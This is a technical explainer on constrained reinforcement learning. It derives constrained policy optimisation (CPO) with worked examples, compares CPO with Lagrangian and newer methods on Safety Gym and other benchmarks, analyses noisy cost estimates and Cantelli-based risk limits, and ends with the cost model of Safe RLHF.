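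$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The policies that meet the last condition form the *trust region*, where predictions from the old data should still be fairly accurate. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 method for ordinary reinforcement learning, solves the same problem without a cost limit. A fixed trust region lets CPO take useful steps, but CPO then loses its strict guarantee for both cost and return.

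### Solving one update

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies the problem further. Let $u$ be the change in the parameters. For small changes, return and cost are roughly linear in $u$. The divergence needs a quadratic approximation, because both it and its slope are zero at the current policy. The problem becomes

$$\max_u\ g^\top u\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top u\le0,\qquad \tfrac12u^\top Hu\le\delta.$$

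The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit $d$, negative when the policy is under it. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly changes in the parameters alter the agent's behaviour.

The problem has two Lagrange multipliers: $\lambda$ for the cost limit, as before, and $\kappa$ for the trust region. For given multipliers the best step is

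$$u=\frac1\kappa H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),$$

which improves the penalised objective with weight $\lambda$. CPO finds both multipliers by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2\kappa}(g-\lambda b)^\top H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)-\lambda c+\kappa\delta.$$

(Achiam and colleagues print the last term at half this size, which belongs to a trust region without the factor ½.) This dual problem has two unknowns instead of thousands. When the cost limit affects the step, its solution is

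$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{r+\kappa c}{s},$$

where $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$.

A policy with two parameters illustrates the update, with $H$ the identity matrix, $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$, $c=-0.1$ and $\delta=0.02$. Raising the first parameter increases both return and cost, while raising the second increases only the return. The trust region is a disc of radius $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$. Without the cost limit, the best step is $(0.141,\,0.141)$, which raises the cost by 0.141, more than the 0.1 allowed. With the limit, $q=2$ and $r=s=1$, so $\kappa=5.77$ and $\lambda=0.42$, and CPO moves the first parameter less and the second further, taking the step $(0.1,\,0.173)$. The predicted gain in return falls by only about 3 per cent, from 0.283 to 0.273.

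With the same gradients and a different starting excess, the weight and the step change:

| Excess $c$ before | Weight $\lambda$ | Step | Predicted excess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | −0.059 |
| −0.1 | 0.42 | (0.1, 0.173) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0.2) | 0 |
| +0.1 | 1.58 | (−0.1, 0.173) | 0 |
| +0.3 | no solution | (−0.2, 0) | +0.1 |

A Lagrangian method would need several rounds to move its weight from 0 to 1.58, whereas CPO can do so in one if its estimates are right.

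Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a real network. The ant's policy has about 4,500 parameters, so $H$ has about 20 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$.

### Line search and recovery

The linear and quadratic formulas are approximations, so the proposed step may leave the trust region or exceed the limit on the surrogate cost. CPO checks both conditions on the recorded data. If the step violates either condition, CPO shortens it and checks again, a procedure called a *backtracking line search*.

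This check catches errors in the linear and quadratic formulas but not errors in the surrogate. With a limit of 0.03 in the two-step example, a change from $p=0.1$ to $p'=0.2$ would pass, although the new policy's true cost is 0.04. The check also cannot detect that the recorded runs were unusually lucky, because it uses the same runs.

The last row of the table needs a different rule. To get from an excess of 0.3 back to the limit, the first parameter would have to fall by 0.3, but the trust region allows a change of only 0.2. CPO then ignores the return and takes the largest permitted step that reduces cost:

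$$u=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Here the recovery step is $(-0.2,\,0)$, which reduces the predicted excess to 0.1. If the gradients stay the same, the next update starts from the row above and can improve the return again. The ordinary step also changes smoothly into the recovery step, turning from $(0,\,0.2)$ to $(-0.2,\,0)$ as the excess rises from 0 to 0.2.

### What the guarantee is worth

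For an exact solution of the trust-region problem, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage. The experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" use $\gamma=0.995$, which raises the multiple to about 5,600.

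These numbers are almost meaningless for the ant. Its expected cost cannot exceed 200 and its limit is 10, so the bound rules nothing out unless $\varepsilon_C$ is below 0.034. Suppose that in one state near the edge, the new policy is one percentage point more likely to step out, and that stepping out adds 10 to the expected cost. Then $\varepsilon_C$ is at least 0.1, and the bound allows the expected cost to exceed the limit by about 560, nearly three times the highest expected cost possible.

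The guarantee is more useful for describing how the excess behaves. As the trust region shrinks, the worst-case excess goes to zero roughly in proportion to $\delta$, because a smaller step also reduces $\varepsilon_C$. As long as each update has a solution, the excess also does not build up over successive updates, because the bound starts from the limit $d$ rather than the previous policy's cost. An engineer can reasonably expect less overshoot from a smaller $\delta$, but cannot use the formula to certify a particular robot. The formula also does not cover errors in the estimates of $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$, so only experiments can show how far CPO exceeds the limit in practice.

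### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues used the strip task described earlier, which they call Circle, and another called Gather. In Gather, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. A point mass, the ant and a simple humanoid learned Circle, and the point mass and the ant also learned Gather. The number of runs per update in the table follows from the amount of data each update used.

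| Agent and task | Cost limit | Steps per run | Approximate runs per update | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Point, Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 3,300 | 5 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 200 | 10 |

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with TRPO, which ignores the limit, and with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method using the same trust-region steps. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly on it for the point mass. PDO usually finished within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle, PDO roughly met the limit until about the 350th update. The ant then learned to run, and its cost rose faster than PDO could increase the penalty weight. For the point mass, a very high starting weight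 of 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the return.

The results favour CPO, though there are reasons for caution. The researchers tried only two step sizes for PDO's weight. They argue that CPO has no such setting to choose, but it needed careful tuning elsewhere. For the ant and the humanoid, they had to limit how far ahead the cost-advantage estimates looked, because otherwise the estimates of $b$ were much too large and led to unsafe steps. In the two-parameter example, if $c=0.1$ and the algorithm estimates $b$ as $(2,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$, it lowers the first parameter by 0.05 and expects to be exactly at the limit, but is still 0.05 over. In every experiment except Point-Gather, the researchers constrained and plotted a raised cost that included a learned prediction of danger.

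Later work on a robotic hand also supports CPO over unconstrained methods. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), CPO had fewer violations than TRPO, with or without a fixed penalty, at three levels of strictness. It learned more slowly, but the final policies all succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. The experiment compared CPO only with versions of TRPO, so it does not show whether a Lagrangian method would have done as well.

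In *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues (2024) chose CPO to train a controller that helps detect faulty actuators. They cited the 2017 result that CPO generally enforces limits better than primal-dual methods. A much larger test in 2019 had found that primal-dual methods enforce them better.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI announced that test, the set of tasks that Stooke and colleagues later used, in *Safety Gym* (2019). It measures safety during training as well as afterwards. Its three researchers, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describe the tasks and the first results in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

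A point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Depending on the task, it must avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of danger, giving 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at the start of every run, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route. Each run lasts 1,000 steps. Every step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to a total, and the expected total must not exceed 25.

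Ray and colleagues trained CPO, TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler method that also keeps each new policy close to the old one. They also trained Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, which add a penalty with an adjustable weight. They trained each algorithm three times on each task and scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost per step during training |
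|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 98 per cent of the excess cost, compared with only about 40 per cent for CPO. CPO's cost over the whole of training, where its guarantee should have helped most, was also more than twice theirs. It earned a higher return, but mostly by breaking the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, so CPO ranked below the Lagrangian methods on nearly every task.

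With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5 per cent of PPO's return, so these robots stayed within the limit without learning the task. CPO exceeded the limit with Doggo by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. The point robot probably gives the fairest comparison because it is easy to steer. With that robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's return with almost no excess, while CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess.

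### Why CPO goes over the limit

Ray and colleagues state that their result contradicts the 2017 paper. They attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace the errors to chance variation in the recorded runs, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method's approximation of $H^{-1}$. They add that recovery steps waste data and do not always work.

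The two studies also differed in ways that made CPO's task harder in 2019. Ray and colleagues left out the learned prediction of danger, which had almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors in 2017. They also estimated the expected cost from fewer runs, using 30 per update (30,000 steps) for the point robot and the car, compared with hundreds or thousands for the point mass in 2017.

But the Lagrangian methods worked with the same 30 runs and kept to the limit. CPO probably didn't because it doesn't use past violations to correct later updates. Its surrogate can be wrong in the same direction every time, as in the two-step example, where it always underestimates the cost. Suppose the true cost after each update is always 3 higher than predicted. CPO targets 25 and gets 28. The next update targets a reduction of 3, and the cost again ends up at 28. A Lagrangian method would keep raising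 its weight until the excess disappeared. This is the integral control described in the previous section, which CPO lacks. Starting fresh at each update avoids the delayed weight that made PDO overshoot, but it also prevents CPO from correcting a persistent error.

Neither approach can avoid all violations. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that learn only from their latest runs have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

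### FOCOPS

First-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS), the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids both the matrix $H$ and the linear approximation of the cost. It first solves CPO's trust-region problem as if the agent could use any policy at all, and only then turns to the neural network. The best unrestricted policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

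where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 0.1, and the second has −0.2 and −0.1. If $\kappa=0.5$, the new probability of the first action is 69 per cent with no penalty, 60 per cent with a weight of 1, and 40 per cent with a weight of 3.

The second stage trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ with ordinary gradient steps. It leaves out recorded states where the policy has already changed too much.

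In theory, $\pi^*$ has the same worst-case guarantee as CPO's update, but solving for the two multipliers would require computing $Z(s)$, which is impractical for large problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose a fixed $\kappa$ by trial and error and adjust $\lambda$ after each round, depending on how far the measured constraint value is above or below its limit. FOCOPS thus returns to adjusting the constraint weight from round to round, whereas CPO solves for it afresh at each update. Zhang and colleagues report better performance than CPO on simulated robots that walk and run, though later comparisons are less consistent.

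### Comparisons since 2023

Researchers no longer treat CPO as the obvious choice. Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared several constrained methods in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* to find out which suit real legged robots, whose physical limits simulators often leave out. The conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers five algorithms.

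In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest rewards, but their violations fluctuated considerably during training, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O, which penalises only the excess over the limit, earned slightly less than PPO-Lagrangian and was steadier. On this evidence, CPO looks much closer to the Lagrangian methods than it did in 2019.

*CSPO* gives more detailed numbers, from nine tasks in Safety-Gymnasium with a limit of 25. It also introduces its own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO). This is a Lagrangian version of PPO with an extra correction that applies only above the limit. If the excess is $c$ and the cost gradient is $b$, the shortest step back to the limit has length $c/\|b\|$ under a linear approximation. An excess of 0.3 requires a step of 0.3 if the gradient has length 1, but only 0.1 if it has length 3. CSPO therefore adds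 a term to the penalty weight:

$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,c)}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The correction is smaller where cost changes steeply, to avoid overshooting, and larger where cost changes slowly. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the excess that one correction should remove. At $\alpha=0$ the method is ordinary PPO-Lagrangian.

Each entry below gives the return near the end of training, averaged over five runs with the extremes left out, followed by the cost in brackets.

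| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,213 (18.3) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) |
| Point robot, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) |
| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) |
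| Car, buttons | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.9 (33.3) |

CPO keeps the ant and the humanoid well within the limit, with a return about 5 per cent below CSPO's. In the two goal tasks it exceeds the limit by about 2, a small but steady excess of the kind a method without memory would produce. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeds the limit on three of the seven tasks, though usually by less.

CSPO has the highest return of the methods that stay within the cost limit on all four navigation tasks, which makes it the strongest candidate there at present. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, FOCOPS had a higher return within the limit, 2,871 compared with 2,008 for CSPO. But FOCOPS had an average cost of about 31 in both goal tasks, and on the humanoid it had a lower return and a higher cost than CPO. The PID-controlled Lagrangian method nearly matched CSPO's return on the ant but reached only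 about a quarter of it in the goal tasks. C-TRPO, a 2025 descendant of CPO that reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies, met the limit on the running robots but had costs of 28 to 35 in three of the four navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian remains a sensible baseline because it is simple and rarely far from the best.

These rankings depend heavily on the set-up. CSPO uses separately chosen values of $\alpha$ for running and for navigation. Its count of training violations excludes the first 30 per cent of training, when an inexperienced robot is most dangerous. Results for the same algorithm also differ between studies. Tetteh and Fleming's CPO policies, for instance, met the same limit on a similar navigation task but earned only a fraction of the return reported here.

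The ranking of the methods changes again when the robot's body or task changes during training. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a half-cheetah with a speed limit and removed or restored a leg every million steps. CPO had a total cost of 496 per condition, compared with 577 for the PID method, 831 for PPO-Lagrangian and 7,368 for PPO without a limit. The three constrained methods earned similar rewards. CPO may benefit from solving for the weight afresh, since a weight that suited the undamaged robot can be wrong for the damaged one. But CPO forgot much more of what it had learned whenever an earlier condition returned. On an ant with missing legs, the PID method had a slightly lower cost than CPO.

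Coursey and colleagues also had a robot arm close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. CPO completed 85 per cent of the tasks, nearly as many as unconstrained PPO, at about 60 per cent of PPO's cost. PPO-Lagrangian completed 12 per cent and the PID method 1 per cent, so their lower costs are little evidence of whether they can work safely. On both running robots, PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 5 and an added safeguard against forgetting had the lowest cost. Its reward was at least as high as CPO's on the half-cheetah and almost equal on the ant.

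## Learning under a noisy safety signal

Before each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) estimates how far the current policy's expected cost is from the limit, and which changes to the policy would lower that cost. Both estimates come from a batch of recorded runs. They can be wrong because costs vary by chance, the batch is small, the network that predicts future costs makes mistakes, or the cost signal does not measure the harm the designer cares about.

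### Where the errors enter an update

The same policy may take the ant outside its strip for 5 steps in one run and 60 in the next, because its actions are partly random. If the cost of a single run has standard deviation $s$, the average over $n$ independent runs has standard deviation $s/\sqrt n$. CPO's update uses this average minus the limit as the excess $c$. A designer can usually reduce the noise in $c$ only by increasing $n$, the number of runs in each batch.

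The cost gradient $b$ depends on cost advantages, and CPO estimates these with the help of a cost critic, a network $\hat V_C$ that predicts future cost. The estimate for an action is

$$\hat A_C=\delta_0+\gamma w\,\delta_1+(\gamma w)^2\delta_2+\cdots,\qquad \delta_t=C_t+\gamma\hat V_C(s_{t+1})-\hat V_C(s_t).$$

At $w=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the recorded costs of the rest of the run minus the prediction for the starting state. This estimate is right on average but noisy. At $w=0$ the estimate uses one recorded cost and relies on the critic for all later costs, so it is less noisy but includes the critic's errors. Setting $w=1$ produced the overestimates of $b$ that led the ant and the humanoid to take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues settled on 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

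Noise can make a gradient estimate too long, because the estimate's expected squared length is the true squared length plus the total variance of the noise. If the noise in each component were twice the size of the component, the estimate would be about $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as long as the true gradient. CPO's corrections would then stop short of the limit, as in the two-parameter example.

The excess, the gradient and the final check on the proposed step all use the same safety signal, so a fault in it affects all three. If the ant's sensor missed one edge of the strip, all three would count crossing that edge as safe.

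CPO's guarantee assumes exact expectations and so covers none of these errors. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges the same gap in its own bounds.

### Batches that look safe

Suppose a policy has a true expected cost of 26, the limit is 25, and the cost of one run has a standard deviation of 30. With 30 runs, the batch size that Ray and colleagues used for the point robot and the car in Safety Gym, the average has a standard deviation of $30/\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$, much larger than the true excess of 1. If the average is roughly normally distributed, it will fall below the limit in about 43 per cent of batches, and the policy will look safe. Reducing that share to 5 per cent would take about 2,400 runs, or 2.4 million steps, for a single update. Similarly, a policy with an expected cost of 24 will look unsafe in about 43 per cent of 30-run batches.

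Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem than an excess of 1, which may not matter much in practice. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, about 37 per cent of 100-run batches will contain none ($0.99^{100}\approx0.37$). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 runs without a catastrophe, since 299 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is at most 0.05. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 such runs.

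Policy B from the earlier comparison of constraints, which incurs a cost of 2,500 in 1 per cent of runs and nothing otherwise, shows how this misleads an algorithm. Its expected cost is 25, but 74 per cent of 30-run batches average 0, and another 22 per cent contain one crash and average 83. No batch can average close to 25. When a batch has no crash, its recorded costs also contain no information about how to avoid one, so the cost gradient depends entirely on what the critic learned from earlier batches.

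### What CPO does about noise

The simplest way for CPO to reduce noise in its estimates is to average over more runs, but halving the error takes four times as many. Its line search checks a step on the same runs that produced it, so it cannot detect when those runs went unusually well by chance. CPO also picks the step with the highest predicted return among those with an acceptable predicted cost, so a step is more likely to qualify if its cost is underestimated.

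Recovery steps come too late to prevent a violation. Noise can also cause unnecessary corrections. With the numbers above, a policy whose true expected cost is 20 appears to exceed the limit in about 18 per cent of batches, and CPO then reduces return to correct a policy that already satisfies the constraint.

Achiam and colleagues therefore built in a factor of safety, which they call *cost shaping*. CPO constrains a raised cost

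$$C^+=C+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps: 20 for the ant and the humanoid, and 5 for the point mass on the circle task. A small network learns this probability from the recorded runs and improves with every update. Since $\Delta$ is never negative, a policy whose expected raised cost is within the limit also meets the real limit, however inaccurate the network is. Shaping makes the signal less sparse as well. An ant heading for the edge incurs part of the cost before it crosses, so even a near miss provides information about danger.

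However, the size of this safety margin is hard to control. If the network predicts a 5 per cent chance of leaving the strip at every step, the discounted total rises by $0.05\times200=10$, which uses up the ant's entire limit. In the task where the ant gathers apples among bombs, Achiam and colleagues scaled $\Delta$ down to a hundredth of its value.

They also trained CPO with and without shaping and compared the true costs. Shaping generally kept the policies closer to the real limit, but CPO nearly met the constraint even without it. These experiments used large batches and a cost that the agent incurred often. The results give little reason to expect that shaping would work for rare crashes, because the predictor needs examples of crashes before it can learn to predict them.

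### Safety margins and their price in data

A designer can also choose the margin directly by requiring an upper confidence bound on the cost, rather than the estimate itself, to stay within the limit. In the example with 30 runs, 95 per cent confidence requires a measured average of at most $25-1.64\times5.5\approx16$. The policy with a true cost of 26 then passes in 3 per cent of batches, but a policy with a true cost of 20, which is within the limit, passes in only 23 per cent.

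Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how much data such caution requires when there are few enough states to list. An agent faces $S$ states and $A$ actions in episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and does not know the transition probabilities. It must find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes that their algorithm needs is

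$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if a violation of up to }\varepsilon\text{ is acceptable,}\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if no violation is.}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. Allowing no violation multiplies the data needed by $H^2/\zeta^2$. With $H = 100$ steps, that factor is 100 when $\zeta = 10$ and 10,000 when $\zeta = 1$.

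This factor arises because the agent has to aim below the limit by some margin $m$ to rule out a violation, which lowers the return it can achieve. The best return is a concave function of the limit, and it falls by at most $H$ as the limit drops by $\zeta$, from its real value to the lowest value that any policy can meet. A margin of $m$ therefore lowers the return by at most $mH/\zeta$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the margin can be no larger than $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, so the agent has to know expected costs to that accuracy. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ in the first formula gives the second.

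The first formula matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems, so a constraint requires almost no extra data if small violations are acceptable. The second matches a lower bound from earlier work on a related problem, in which the learner can sample any state at will, so a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid the need for extra data.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, so that the agent tries them and learns what they cost. It lowers the cost limit to compensate. The allowance shrinks as the agent gains experience. With high probability, the policy that the algorithm returns at the end does not violate the original limit, but this guarantee does not cover every policy it runs while learning. Liu and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, so their formulas do not give the number of runs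 that a simulated ant needs.

### Correcting part of a violation

An algorithm can also react too strongly to a noisy estimate. *CSPO* explains that aiming exactly for the limit can be too aggressive when gradient estimates are noisy, so its extra correction removes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the measured excess at a time. With $\alpha=0.3$, a real excess of 10 falls to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4. With $\alpha=0.85$, it falls to 1.5 in one correction.

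A simplified case shows the benefit of partial correction. Suppose the measured excess has a random error with a standard deviation of 5.5, the correction works on both sides of the limit, and the linear formula behind it is exact. A full correction passes the whole error on to the next policy, so the true cost scatters around the limit with a standard deviation of 5.5. With $\alpha=0.3$ the standard deviation is only 2.3, because the policy reflects an average over many batches. With $\alpha=0.85$ it is 4.7. These figures are a rough guide for CSPO, because its extra term acts only above the limit.

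In its experiments, *CSPO* sets $\alpha$ to 0.85 for walking and running robots, where violations tend to be sudden and large, and to 0.3 for navigation, where they build up gradually. When the point robot had to reach goals, larger values restored safety sooner but temporarily reduced the reward. The paper also proposes setting $\alpha$ to the measured excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 30 gives 0.2, and a cost of 50 or more gives 1. This suits noisy estimates because a small measured excess is more likely than a large one to be sampling error.

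The rule divides the correction by the squared length of the cost gradient. Noise inflates the estimate of that length, so the correction is too weak. The implementation smooths the divisor over successive updates and caps extreme values, but *CSPO* still lists noisy gradients, from costs that are rare or change abruptly, as a limitation.

Noise is especially disruptive when a penalty switches on at the limit, because a policy just below the limit may appear to cross it repeatedly while hardly changing. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents behave erratically near the limit during training, and adds a squared penalty that starts below it. With a multiplier of 2 and a damping factor of 0.5, for instance, the penalty starts $2/0.5=4$ units below the limit.

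### Bounding the chance of exceeding a budget

A constraint on how often runs exceed a budget is even harder to check. If the permitted share is 2 per cent, 100 runs from a policy at that threshold contain two violations on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the estimated share is typically wrong by 70 per cent of its true value. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces a method called Canary that uses the mean and variance of the cost instead of counting violations.

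Let $Z$ be the cost return of one run, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any $t>0$ and $u\ge0$, Markov's inequality applied to the square of $Z-\mu+u$ gives

$$\Pr(Z-\mu\ge t)\le\frac{\mathbb E[(Z-\mu+u)^2]}{(t+u)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u=\sigma^2/t$, where it becomes

$$\Pr(Z-\mu\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

This is *Cantelli's inequality*. No bound that uses only the mean and variance, and holds for every distribution, can be tighter. To keep the chance of exceeding a budget $d$ below $\delta$, set $t=d-\mu$ and require the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$. Rearranging gives Canary's constraint:

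$$\Big(\frac1\delta-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le d.$$

For $\delta=0.02$, the factor on the left is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. With a budget of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean cost can be at most 30. If costs followed a normal distribution, a mean of 79 would be low enough.

CPO's machinery needs quantities that add up over the steps of a run, and a squared total is not obviously one. But if $y_t$ is the cost so far, then without discounting

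$$Z^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

For example, costs of 1 and then 2 contribute 1 and 8, which add up to $3^2$. Canary adds $y_t$ to the state, much as Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget, so it can use CPO's formulas to predict how an update will change the mean and variance. If one step cannot bring the predicted mean below the budget, Canary only reduces the mean. Once one step can, Canary tries to satisfy the constraint above. It optimizes reward only when both conditions can be met in one step.

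The mean and variance are steadier than a count because more runs contribute to them. A count uses the share $p$ of runs that exceed the budget, and an estimate of the average cost of the worst runs uses a share $\delta$. Canary uses the share $f$ of runs that have any cost, which is 1 for a robot that uses some battery power in every run. With $N$ runs, the variance of each estimate divided by its squared size is proportional to $1/(pN)$, $1/(\delta N)$ and $1/(fN)$ respectively. As the constraint becomes stricter, $p$ and $\delta$ shrink towards zero while $f$ stays the same.

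The advantage disappears when the only cost is a rare crash, because then $f$ is as small as $p$. A batch without a crash has a mean cost and variance of zero, so Canary would accept the policy however small $\delta$ is. The proof also assumes that nonzero costs do not become too uneven across runs, which excludes cases where one extreme run dominates the variance.

The tests used a simulated ant with a limited battery, a point robot that must reach goals among hazards, and a small grid of ice with dangerous squares. Each method was allowed a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the budget and was trained 30 times on each task. The figures below are averages over the second half of training. CPO here limits the measured share of violations, and CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst runs.

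| Task | Method | Runs over budget | Trainings that met the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Point robot | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

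Canary had the lowest rate of violations on every task, but at a large loss of reward. Without a constraint, the ant earned a reward of 1,321 and the point robot 69. For the point robot, CVaR-CPO met the limit as often as Canary and earned 60 per cent more reward.

Cantelli's inequality did not certify most of these policies. With the ant and the point robot, every training run ended up breaking Canary's own constraint on average. The typical mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the budget for the ant and 5.0 for the point robot, instead of the required seven. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. The real rates were lower because actual costs are less extreme than the worst distribution the inequality allows. But the costs are also far from normally distributed. If they were normal with the same mean and variance,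 violations would be about 2 million times rarer for the ant and about 30,000 times rarer for the point robot. A designer who assumed a normal distribution to be less cautious than Canary would badly underestimate the risk.

### A learned judge as the safety signal

A simple rule decides whether the ant's step is unsafe, but no such rule exists for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so the cost has to come from people or from a model of their judgements. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) already gets its rewards this way. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the language model is the policy.

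*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost model and a constraint. Paid annotators first marked each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separate rankings matter for a prompt asking for advice on becoming a serial killer, because a detailed answer follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer. With a single ranking, annotators have to decide on their own how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

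The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For a prompt $x$ with a more harmful answer $y_1$ and a less harmful answer $y_2$, it minimises

$$-\log S\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log S\big(l_1C(x,y_1)\big)-\log S\big(l_2C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $S(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the label $l$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. On its own it would leave the zero point arbitrary, since adding 10 to every score changes no difference. The other two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, and this gives a limit of zero a meaning.

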